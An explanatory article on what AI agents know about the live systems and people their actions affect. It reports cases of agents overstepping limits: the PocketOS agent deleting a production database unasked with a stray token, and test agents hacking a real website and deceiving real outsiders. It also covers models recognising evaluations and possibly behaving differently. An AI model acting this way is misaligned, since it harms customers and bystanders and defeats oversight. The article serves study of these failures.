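# What AI agents in live systems know about the people they affect and the cost of failure

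## AI agents in live systems and the meaning of situational awareness

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as running commands, and reading their results. Companies first used agents mainly to write code. They now also let agents work on live systems, which customers are using while the agent works. There, an agent may restart a service, change a setting or delete stored data. A command can run without error and still cut off people the agent didn't know existed. The likelihood of this depends a good deal on what the agent knows about its surroundings, which is called situational awareness.

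In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent lists the company's storage volumes (virtual disks rented from a cloud provider) and finds one called "orders-old". No server seems to use it. The company's ordering service does need the volume, but reads it only when restarting. If the agent deletes the volume, the ordering service will keep running until its next restart, then fail, and customers will no longer be able to place orders.

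### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. A tool is anything the model can call to read or change the world outside its own text, such as a search, a command line or a cloud provider's controls. Bolin (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The surrounding program assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model writes its final message.

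In the storage case, the first request might be for a list of volumes, the next for the servers attached to each, and the last for a deletion. Codex sends the whole conversation again at each step, so the model can use only that text and what it learned in training.

Bolin also lists what the prompt contains before any work starts: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, when it must ask the user), any instructions that the developer or the user has stored, the current folder and the user's request. By default, none of these items identifies the people who rely on a system or the harm that breaking it would cause, though the stored instructions could if somebody has included that information.

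### Live systems, test systems and the people who run them

Engineers call a live system a production system. *Production*, a glossary entry from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), defines it as the environment that actual users reach. A test system is a copy or simulation in which mistakes should not affect real users. A staging system is a common kind of test system, where a team rehearses a change before releasing it. It may be anything from a single machine to an exact duplicate of production.

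The difference between a development sandbox and production matters more once agents are involved, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE*, drawing on their work at Google. A sandbox contains failures, but a wrong action in production can cause immediate, widespread disruption to a service. Because an agent works faster and at larger scale than a human operator, the damage can also spread faster.

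Site reliability engineering is the practice of keeping large live services working. Its staff monitor a service, investigate when something looks wrong, decide on a remedy and carry it out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in that role. When a service becomes slower than its target just after a routine update, the agent looks up what changed recently and who owns the service, runs a few well-chosen queries on its logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy such as switching the new feature off. Any change then goes through checks and a gradual release, with conditions for reversing it. According to the paper, much of the work in such settings is searching for evidence across several tools.

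### Endsley's three levels

The study of situational awareness grew mainly out of aviation accidents. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined the term formally in a 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* restates her definition as three levels: perceiving the elements of an environment within a volume of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future state.

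In the storage case, the agent correctly perceives the volume's name, its size, the date of its last change and that no server is attached. But Endsley's definition ties perception to a span of time, and the agent has looked at a single moment. The dependency shows only when the ordering service restarts, so the agent would have to read a start-up script or the log of an earlier restart to perceive it.

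Comprehension relates such facts to a goal. Suppose the agent has opened the start-up script and found the line that names "orders-old". The agent comprehends the line if it connects it with the company's need to take orders and recognises that the data may be old but still needed. It has to work this out without help from the task description, which mentions only the bill.

Projection is the hardest of the three in this case because the deletion will look harmless at first. The agent has to foresee that the next restart will fail and that customers will then be unable to order. An agent that deletes the volume and checks the shop a minute later will find it still working and may wrongly report success, because it checked before the restart.

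*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems pass work to each other, gives the example of a locked door. A useful handover report states that the door is locked, that it blocks the current goal, and that whoever takes over will soon need a particular key. If a report lists every fact without marking which ones matter, the recipient has to work that out again.

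*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to AI agents by grading the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. Reasoning that treats the request as routine gets the lowest grade. The next grade is for reasoning that mentions the risky element as a plain fact, the one after that is for reasoning that treats it as a cause for concern, and the highest is for reasoning that spells out a future consequence. In both versions of one scenario, a user makes the same request for a computer to shut down at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original version and is an intensive-care monitor in the altered one. The grades cover only what an agent writes, so an agent that registered the monitor but wrote nothing about it would score as unaware.

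### Five questions before a consequential action

An action is consequential here if it changes something that other people or systems may rely on. Deleting a volume is consequential, for example, while listing volumes is not. Shang and colleagues draw on older risk-assessment frameworks to separate six mechanisms for varying how dangerous an action is: how harmful the direct result is, how many things the action touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can restore what it changed.

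Most of these factors correspond to things an agent could find out. The number of things touched and the systems behind them are both about who depends on the target. Harmfulness and vulnerability together make up the cost of failure. Restoration is a separate question. Review describes the controls around the agent and determines how much depends on the agent's own answers. The work itself adds two questions, whether the system is live and whether the task covers the action, so an agent should be able to answer five in total.

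1. Is the system live? The company's storage account is, though it may hold test volumes too, and the name "orders-old" does not settle which kind this one is.
2. Who depends on it? The ordering service does, and through it the customers and the staff who fill their orders. Engineers call everything an action could harm its blast radius.
3. What would failure cost? The total includes lost sales, and also harm that has no market price, such as a customer going without something urgent.
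4. Can the action be undone? That depends on whether a copy of the volume exists, how complete it is and how long restoring it would take.
5. Is the action within scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task authorises? "Cut the storage bill" plausibly covers waste. It is much less clear that it covers data belonging to the ordering service.

Instructions to agents are often incomplete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents given incomplete operations instructions, found that the damage from a misreading depended on what the task let the agent change. A mistake stayed contained when the action changed one bounded object, but could spread when it affected a control system shared by many services. Even on tasks where mistakes stayed contained, agents finished the work safely only 24 to 35% of the time.

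The answers also go out of date. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of taking one group of servers out of service, which might carry little risk on an ordinary day but a lot during a regional peak in traffic. An agent that checked the facts in the morning may need to check them again before it acts.

### The other meaning of situational awareness

Researchers in AI safety use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper explains the last condition with the example of a man who wakes with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. The man is Pitt but does not know it, so if the story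 mentions a medicine that Pitt must take every day, he will not go looking for it.

They worry that a model that recognises a safety test could behave well during it and differently after release. Much later work focuses on the ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to tell evaluation from deployment, and separates it from a model's tendency to consider whether it is being evaluated and act on that. Both are difficult to measure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an exchange is a test does not reveal whether the model recognised it as one during the original task.

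Some writers place both senses under one heading. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, sets Endsley's sequence beside current studies of language models and finds that those studies cover whether a model can tell if it is in training, testing or use, detect outside risks, and adjust its behaviour to fit. For operational work it is better to keep the senses separate, because a model can have either without the other. A model that knows it is in ordinary commercial use may be working on a staging copy, where its mistakes affect nobody, while a model under evaluation may have tools that reach the real internet.

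The second of these happened in July 2026, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, mistook real people outside the exercise for simulated characters in it and acted against them. In follow-up experiments, the model often inferred that one of these people was an AI agent because the person's code repository contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. This case involves both senses of situational awareness, because the model's belief that it was in a test led it to conclude wrongly that its surroundings were not live.

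*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model's reasoning included a resolution to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in an evaluation. The model could misjudge its surroundings. It suspected that one file fingerprint was synthetic because it counted 63 characters, where the researchers counted 64. But a model that keeps to this resolution can be careful even when it guesses wrong about whether its surroundings are real.

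### Knowledge, permission and concern

An agent could answer every question about "orders-old" correctly and still have no authority to delete it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When a release starts to break older software, an agent may count the affected versions, write patches and prepare a rollback, but a person chooses among the remedies because that choice means accepting a risk. Bilal and colleagues likewise separate the power to propose a change from the power to apply it. Access can also be mistaken for authority. Login credentials that allow an agent to delete any volume in the account are evidence of what it can do, but very weak evidence of what anyone wanted it to do.

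Concern, as distinct from awareness, here means how much weight a model gives to foreseen harm when choosing an action. The term implies nothing about whether the model feels anything. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the July episode in simulation, adding more and more statements to the model's working notes that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged this when asked directly, but continued just as often. Six of the seven models tested showed a similar gap between what they acknowledged and what they did, although the gap was clear in only three when the researchers asked just whether the person was real.

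The company in the example has the same outage whether the agent does not know about the restart or knows and gives it no weight, but better information could help only in the first case.

### What employees know and agents have to find

An engineer who has spent years at the company might leave "orders-old" alone without being able to cite a document that explains why. Perhaps they saw a colleague move the old orders onto it, or remember when a restart failed. People rarely write such things down, because everyone who needs to know them already does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the primary data and the recovery data. An operator who thinks of one set as "the backup" is making a distinction that the access rights do not reflect.

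Written records, where they exist, are scattered. Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that the record of how Google's engineers handle an incident was spread across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, so rebuilding it by hand was slow and often incomplete. Bilal and colleagues add work orders, manuals and handover notes to the list of sources, and observe that the information an operator needs is often present but hard to find because names are inconsistent and tools do not connect.

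An agent's training may have taught it a lot about storage volumes in general, including that some services attach one only briefly, but it has taught the agent nothing about this company's volume. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before." Saved notes can carry facts across sessions, but only if the agent learned and recorded them in an earlier one. Anthropic's guide also warns against instructions that falsely assume shared context, such as a manager's request to "clear out the unused storage" that doesn't explain what counts as unused.

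The agent can read a start-up script or a year of logs faster than any employee, but it needs a reason to look. Anthropic's guide recommends using names, folder locations and timestamps to judge what a file is for and whether it matters. These are usually good clues, but the name and date of "orders-old" both suggest that it is no longer needed. A new employee might draw the same conclusion, but would probably know that they were new and might ask a colleague.

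Missing context is any relevant fact that the agent never had, did not look up or lost. Loss is the least obvious of the three. When a conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, the surrounding program replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's guide cautions that an aggressive summary can drop details that turn out to matter later. For example, an agent might read the ordering service's start-up script early in the job, while looking into something else, and no longer have the line about "orders-old" when it reaches the list of volumes to delete.

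## Telling a live system from a test system

A system is live if what happens to it affects real people or organisations. This is slightly wider than Virginia's definition of production as the environment that users reach, because a company can depend on a system that no user sees, such as an archive its accountants open once a year. A system's name does not affect whether it is live, since customers would depend on the "orders-old" volume just as much if it were called "test-3".

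The definition applies to the specific thing an action changes, which may be much smaller than a server. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on the access that companies give to coding agents, describes two agents that deleted database tables on production systems while helping developers find bugs. Each developer had recently created the table as scratch space and meant to rebuild it, so the tables weren't live even though the servers were, and nobody lost anything. A system can also be live in only one respect. For example, if a staging copy of a shop still sends email to customers' real addresses, a trial order could email a real customer, though other experiments on the copy are safe.

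### Signs that can mislead

An agent rarely sees the people its actions would affect. It has to infer whether they exist from names, credentials, network connections and its task description, any of which can be wrong.

A system's name shows what someone intended when they chose it, which may not match what the system is. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes a live database that was erased because it was wrongly labelled. Claude Opus 5 was working on a personal website and ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. The command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the address of the live database. Prisma emptied it, and the site lost the contents of all 22 tables, including its users and reviews. The developer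 was able to recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

Credentials are no better as evidence. On the team with the scratch tables, developers' machines held credentials for production databases, so an agent that knew it was in a development environment still did not know which databases its commands could reach.

Network access doesn't reliably show whether a system is live. A hospital may keep its live records system off the internet, and a test system may have an internet connection by design or by accident. The task description may also be wrong, either because the person who wrote it misunderstood the set-up or because somebody changed the set-up afterward.

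Models also judge whether a system is live by how realistic it looks. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents ran a simulated habitat with a crew. In early trials, they worked out that the habitat was simulated, partly because people had placeholder names and two readings had the same timestamp. The researchers put in realistic dates and made the clock advance a little with every action. After these and other corrections, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports, though it still was one. Real systems also have clumsy names and faulty clocks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of the company's models took the year, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged.

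Errors of this kind may tend toward judging real people to be simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the person in the July incident was real, they found many clearly invalid arguments that the person was simulated and no clearly invalid ones that the person was real.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

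The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets software give commands to a provider, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent a single command containing the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether a volume belongs to staging or production. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

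Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation on this or checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters for their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old copy, which got the firms working again, but with three months of data missing. Firms that had joined during those months were not in the restored database, but the billing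 system kept charging them.

News reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage. The figure comes from Crane's post and covers only the time up to when he wrote it, when the data was still missing. The data was restored on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out, although Crane's post describes alerting the executive publicly within ten minutes on the Friday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

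*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. It confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It also explains that the deletion took effect at once because the agent sent it as a command, whereas customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee gave the same explanation to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Anyone who assumed from using the dashboard that a deletion sent as a command could also be undone would have been wrong. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extended the 48-hour period to commands.

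The two accounts differ on the backups and the token. Crane, writing before the recovery, believed the recent backups were lost. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that could be limited this way, but concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which one to choose.

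Railway's account therefore supports the details about the token, the command and the recovery, while those about the staging task, the credential mismatch and the scenes at the rental counters come from Crane. The evidence that the agent believed the deletion would stay within staging is its own explanation, written afterwards in answer to an angry customer. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such statements come from patterns in training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. The explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what the model had represented internally when it sent the command. It is also unclear whether staging and production shared the volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

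Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the provider's system treats them the same, and that an agent often does not. This is a fair point about the words themselves, but the people at PocketOS had not known what their token could do either, and nothing in the command would have warned a person reading it.

### Two cyber tests that reached real systems

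The agent at PocketOS deleted data belonging to the company it was working for, but in two incidents in 2026, agents under evaluation acted against outsiders who had no connection with the work.

OpenAI (2026) reported the first on 4 August. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, was running exercises in which a model has to find information hidden in a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The name of one fictional target also happened to match a real web domain. A model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, broke into it, and operated it using credentials it had found.

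Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company normally checks that an invented name does not belong to an existing business or website, but this domain was little known and the check missed it. It also says that people register new domains all the time, so a name that is fictional when a test is written may not stay so. The models had better evidence than the name, because their instructions also gave the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed within those addresses. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A model could have detected the mismatch by comparing the address it had reached with those in its instructions. It could also have detected that it was on the internet, which meant that at least one thing in its instructions was false.

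The second incident is the July test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated characters. The test instructions were also unclear about scope. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were to attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they could do online. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen were by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things opened accounts with real outside companies.

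The simulated network was a test system, but the internet connected to it was live, so calling the whole exercise "a test" was true but not very helpful. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. The missing instruction only partly explains the behaviour. Some prompts also wrongly suggested that the task had no solution within its scope, and AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Permission to download a tool does not imply permission to deceive a stranger, and a reader who wanted to respect the task's limits could probably have inferred that.

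### What each mistake costs

An agent can mistake a live system for a test, as happened at Irregular, or a test system for a live one. Mistaking a test for a live system usually wastes time, because the agent asks an unnecessary question, waits for an approval, or declines a harmless step. The people running it notice quickly and can correct it. When an agent mistakes a live system for a test, strangers can lose their bookings, and nobody may notice until the damage has spread.

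Suppose, for illustration, that asking a manager about "orders-old" takes $20 of the manager's time, and that deleting a volume the shop needs would cost $20,000. Deleting it without asking has an expected cost of $20,000 times the probability that the volume is live, so asking is cheaper unless the agent is more than 99.9% sure that nobody depends on it. This assumes that the manager knows the answer, which may be optimistic. If an action's worst outcome were a $10 repeat of a calculation, asking would never be worthwhile.

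This calculation leaves out how frequent requests affect the people who answer them. On the team with the scratch tables, three developers had switched off the approval step for their agents because routine confirmations interrupted their work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which the company connects with approval fatigue. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but someone who has approved requests all morning is likely to read the next one less carefully. If a team removes the approval step altogether, the agent won't ask anyone before acting on a volume that turns out to be live. Treating every test system as live can therefore increase the risk of treating a live system as a test system.

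Teams also have a reason to set their agents to ask less often than the figures above would justify. They deal with every needless interruption themselves, while much of the harm from a wrong deletion falls on their customers and their customers' customers.

### Assuming that a system is live

One response is for an agent to assume that a system is live unless it has evidence to the contrary. GPT-6 Astra's resolution to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise comes close to this, but what an agent is told can be wrong. Irregular told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Evidence that a system is not live has to concern who would be affected. An agent has such evidence about a scratch table it created ten minutes ago, as long as it has not let anyone else use it. For a volume that existed before it arrived, it would need a reliable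 record of what uses the volume, or confirmation from someone responsible for it.

Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on this side. Such a model will sooner or later suspect a simulation while working on somebody's real database, and following the rule is safer than acting on that suspicion.

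The main objection is that the rule would block useful testing. Teams build staging systems so that they can break them, and a rehearsal is of little use if the agent refuses to delete anything. The problem is worse for security tests, which are meant to find out what a model could do to a realistic network. A model that treats every realistic network as somebody's property will show very little of what it can do. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical too, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic.

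In ordinary operations, a good reply is that the rule need apply only to consequential actions. An agent can read logs and work on its own copy of the data without settling whether the original is live. On a staging system, the team can settle the question once, at the start, for everything within a stated boundary. Separate credentials for staging and production would make that boundary firmer.

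This reply is not enough by itself for security tests, because the evaluator wants to see the consequential actions. A clear boundary between test and live systems still helps. Irregular had supplied internal addresses, and AISI had listed its simulated networks. An agent that acted freely inside those limits and assumed everything outside them was live could have completed either exercise as its designers intended. At AISI, it could also have downloaded published tools from the internet, because that changes nothing for anybody else. That approach would have excluded opening accounts under false pretences and breaking into an unlisted website.

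A default belief also does little unless it changes what the agent does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested this with 69 operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways. Half of the wordings placed the operation on a contained system, and half placed it on a shared or production one. The agents were barely less likely to act on the shared and production systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Approvals were switched off, so the study measured the agents' own judgement, without a person to catch mistakes.

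If the rule covers only consequential actions, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, which can be difficult. The Prisma command that emptied the live database in July was called "migrate diff". A diff is a comparison, so an agent that checks whether a system is live only before commands that sound destructive would probably have run it without checking.

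## Who is affected by an action

An affected party is anyone who bears a consequence of an action, whether or not they use the system directly. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the bookings database, it affected the people at the rental counters on Saturday, though most of them had probably never heard of PocketOS.

### Kinds of affected party

Direct users use a system themselves. At PocketOS, they were the staff of the car rental firms, and the drivers who had booked cars were their customers. Operators run and repair the system. That weekend they included Crane and the people at Railway who recovered the data.

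A system can also hold data about people who aren't using it at the time. For example, a driver who returned a car in March might have needed the record in April to dispute a charge. Actions can also affect bystanders who have no link to the system, such as the owner of the real website that a model broke into during Irregular's exercise.

An agent can find direct users easily because they have accounts and show up in logs, but those users' customers may not appear in any record it can read. A 2026 outage at Telstra, an Australian phone company, disrupted passenger trains in Victoria for more than a day, disrupted payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses, and left taxis unable to collect fares. These details come from The Nationals, a party that was criticising the government over the outage. Passengers could be stranded without being Telstra customers, so a list of the company's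 customers would not have included everyone affected.

### Blast radius and actual harm

An action's blast radius, meaning all the systems and people it could harm, is usually larger than the set it actually harms. The agents that deleted scratch tables harmed nobody, but customers could have needed other tables on the same servers.

An outage in Australia shows how the same change can affect two groups and harm only one. On 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers were upgrading a firewall for Optus, the country's second-largest phone company. They isolated the firewall without first diverting the calls that passed through it. According to RNZ, an independent review by Kerry Schott found that this affected both ordinary calls and calls to the emergency number, 000. The ordinary calls went through by another route, but many of the emergency calls failed. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded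 in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls did not connect over almost 14 hours, and that the review linked the outage to two deaths.

An engineer who tested the upgrade by making an ordinary call would have found nothing wrong, and would not have learned of the risk from the company's records either. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by Lorin Hochstein, lists the mistakes the review identified, including classifying the change as "no impact" and recording the firewall as "low risk" in the company's inventory. The engineers isolated the firewall as a precaution because they had doubts about the procedure, although nobody had done so in the previous six upgrades of that type.

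Schott blamed the mistakes on carelessness. Hochstein objects that the review doesn't cover why those classifications made sense to the people who chose them. The objection is reasonable and matters for agents too, because an agent that consulted the inventory would have read "low risk" and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Before acting, an agent can at best estimate the blast radius, meaning the people the action could affect. The actual harm depends on details that may be hard to check in advance, such as whether calls reroute automatically. The blast radius is therefore the better guide to whether to go ahead. An action that turns out to be harmless may still have had a large blast radius.

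### Tracing the reach of a deletion

A dependency graph records which services rely on which others. To find what an action could affect, an agent starts with the thing it plans to change and works outward to everything that relies on it. Suppose the company that owns "orders-old" has the following records.

| Service | Relies on | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering service | "orders-old" | At each restart |
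| Website | Ordering service | For every order |
| Phone app | Ordering service | For every order |
| Warehouse screens | Ordering service | While staff pack orders |

The agent could trace the deletion as follows.

1. List everything that relies directly on "orders-old". Only the ordering service does.
2. List everything that relies on the ordering service. This adds the website, the phone app and the warehouse screens.
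3. Repeat until no new names appear. The agent should keep a list of the services it has already checked, because some graphs contain loops. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) found services that call themselves in data from the Chinese company Alibaba.
4. Find the people who use the services on the list. The website has 31,000 customers and the app has 16,000, but 7,000 people use both, so the total is 40,000 customers rather than 47,000. The warehouse adds 25 staff.
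5. Go back over each link and ask when a failure would pass along it. Nothing would happen until the ordering service restarted, and then the website and the app would both stop taking orders.

The blast radius is therefore 40,000 customers and 25 staff, though probably far fewer would be harmed. If customers place about 50 orders an hour and the company repairs the service in two hours, about 100 customers will try to order and fail.

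### How the count goes wrong

A gap close to the thing being changed hides everything beyond it. If the first row of the table is missing, the agent counts zero customers instead of 40,000. If only the phone app's row is missing, the agent misses just the 9,000 customers who use nothing but the app. A volume that really is unused also gives a count of zero, so an agent that gets zero should ask how the company made the record.

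Some dependencies are never recorded. A graph built only from the calls between services will omit a program that reads another's stored data without calling it. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) describes a method that finds both kinds of link by analysing source code, but leaves asynchronous calls, where the caller does not wait for a reply, to future work. Dependencies can also cross company boundaries. *Issue #481* of the newsletter SRE Weekly links to reports on a Google Cloud outage and on a Cloudflare storage service that depended on Google Cloud. Google's map of its own services would probably not include the websites that relied on Cloudflare's services.

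Other records were once correct but are now out of date. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) reports that dependencies change while services are running and often don't appear in any fixed configuration. In the Alibaba data, each dependency graph covered more than 45 different call patterns on average, and the mix of patterns changed over time. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* also notes that production records of this kind are often missing a lot of data. If someone moved the old orders onto "orders-old" last week, a graph from last month will not show the link.

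Dependencies that are active only occasionally are especially easy to miss. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) presents a tool that maps the dependencies among running services by monitoring them, without reading their configuration. In three minutes it found all 32 links among 20 services. But the researchers had built those services themselves and sent them traffic at a steady rate, so nearly every link was equally busy. They say they have no evidence of how well the tool covers rarely used paths.

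The ordering service's link to "orders-old" is such a path. If the service restarts once every six weeks, a three-minute watch at a random time has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a restart. A longer watch helps with dependencies that follow a calendar. A watch of about a month would catch an accounting program that reads the volume on the last day of each month. Restarts may follow no schedule, so even a long watch could miss them.

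Organisations can miscount the effects of an outage even afterwards, when they have their own records to check. Optus first told the Australian government that its 2025 outage had affected up to 10 emergency calls, but the number was over 600, according to *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* by Chisholm, an Australian official. After an earlier outage, in 2023, Optus reported 229 failed emergency calls and later corrected this to at least 2,697, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Published figures may also count something other than people. In July 2026 the communications regulator took Optus to court over the 2025 outage, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026), but this figure does not show how many people needed help.

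### User-minutes

The size of an outage can be measured in user-minutes, which are the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. Unlike a count of people, this includes how long they go without the service. If all 40,000 customers lose the ability to order for two hours, the outage comes to 4.8 million user-minutes.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) measures outages in user-minutes to decide which ones phone companies must report. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* traces the reporting system to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged phone lines and led to reports of mobile outages in Lower Manhattan. The FCC adopted user-minutes in 2004 so that it could apply one measure to every kind of network.

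The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications*, as in force in August 2026, requires a cable or landline company to notify the commission within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and totals at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 people for 30 minutes just reaches that threshold, as does one that affects 3,000 people for five hours.

The rules count the people an outage "potentially" affects, not how much it harms them. The figures are partly estimates. For example, a mobile company multiplies the number of cell sites that failed by its average number of users per site.

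This choice makes a large difference in a case like the 2025 Optus outage. If each of the 455 failed calls came from a different person, and each person had no access to the emergency number for 14 hours, the total would be about 382,000 user-minutes, well below the American threshold. If the count includes everyone who would have been unable to get through, about 1,070 customers are enough to reach the threshold, and Optus had far more than that in the affected areas. The wider count is more sensible for an emergency service, because people depend on being able to call even on days when they don't need to.

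### A million casual users and one hospital

If a video site fails for two minutes while a million people are using it, the outage totals 2 million user-minutes. If a hospital loses its patient records system for 12 hours, or 720 minutes, the total depends on whom the system's supplier counts. Counting the hospital as one customer gives 720 user-minutes, counting the 800 staff who use the system gives 576,000, and adding 500 patients brings the total to 936,000.

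The hospital's outage is very likely worse than the video site's, though it is smaller by any of these counts. Most of the video site's users will reload the page and carry on. At the hospital, a doctor may have to prescribe a drug without being able to check the patient's allergies. User-minutes count every minute equally, regardless of what a person was doing or how long they had already been without the service.

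The FCC's rules partly address this problem by requiring cable and landline companies to report outages of at least 30 minutes that may affect certain important sites, however few user-minutes are involved. The 30-minute minimum would still exclude a two-minute failure. The sites can include nuclear power plants, major military installations and large airports. The definition does not name hospitals, though its list is not exhaustive. If a switch that routes emergency calls loses that ability for 30 minutes, the phone company must report the outage regardless of the number of user-minutes, and must alert the affected emergency call centre within 30 minutes of discovering it.

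A list of important sites is useful, but an agent also needs to know what people are using the system for. A hospital would probably be on that list, but its canteen menu can be offline for a day without much harm. A system can also matter more at some times than others, as payroll does the day before staff are paid.

The agent should also find out whether people have another way to do what they need. Australian phones are supposed to switch to another company's network when an emergency call fails, but only 66 callers managed this during the 2025 outage. According to James, some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch, and Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long in silence. A backup built into a system may therefore not help the people who need it.

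How the lost time is spread also matters. A total of 720 user-minutes could be one person without a service for 12 hours or 720 people without it for a minute. In the storage case, nearly all of the 40,000 customers could probably wait two hours to order, but if the company sells medical supplies, a few might not be able to. A dependency graph would show how to reach those customers' accounts, but not that their orders were urgent. An estimate of who is affected should therefore describe the most serious use of the system as well as the total.

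### What users report and systems miss

Engineers usually learn about outages from telemetry, the measurements and logs that a system produces about itself. At Optus, the telemetry was misleading. In an early statement, which Australia's Department of Infrastructure released, the company said that ordinary calls were connecting after the upgrade and national call volumes looked normal. It learned how serious the problem was when a customer contacted it at about 1.30 pm, 13 hours after the upgrade began.

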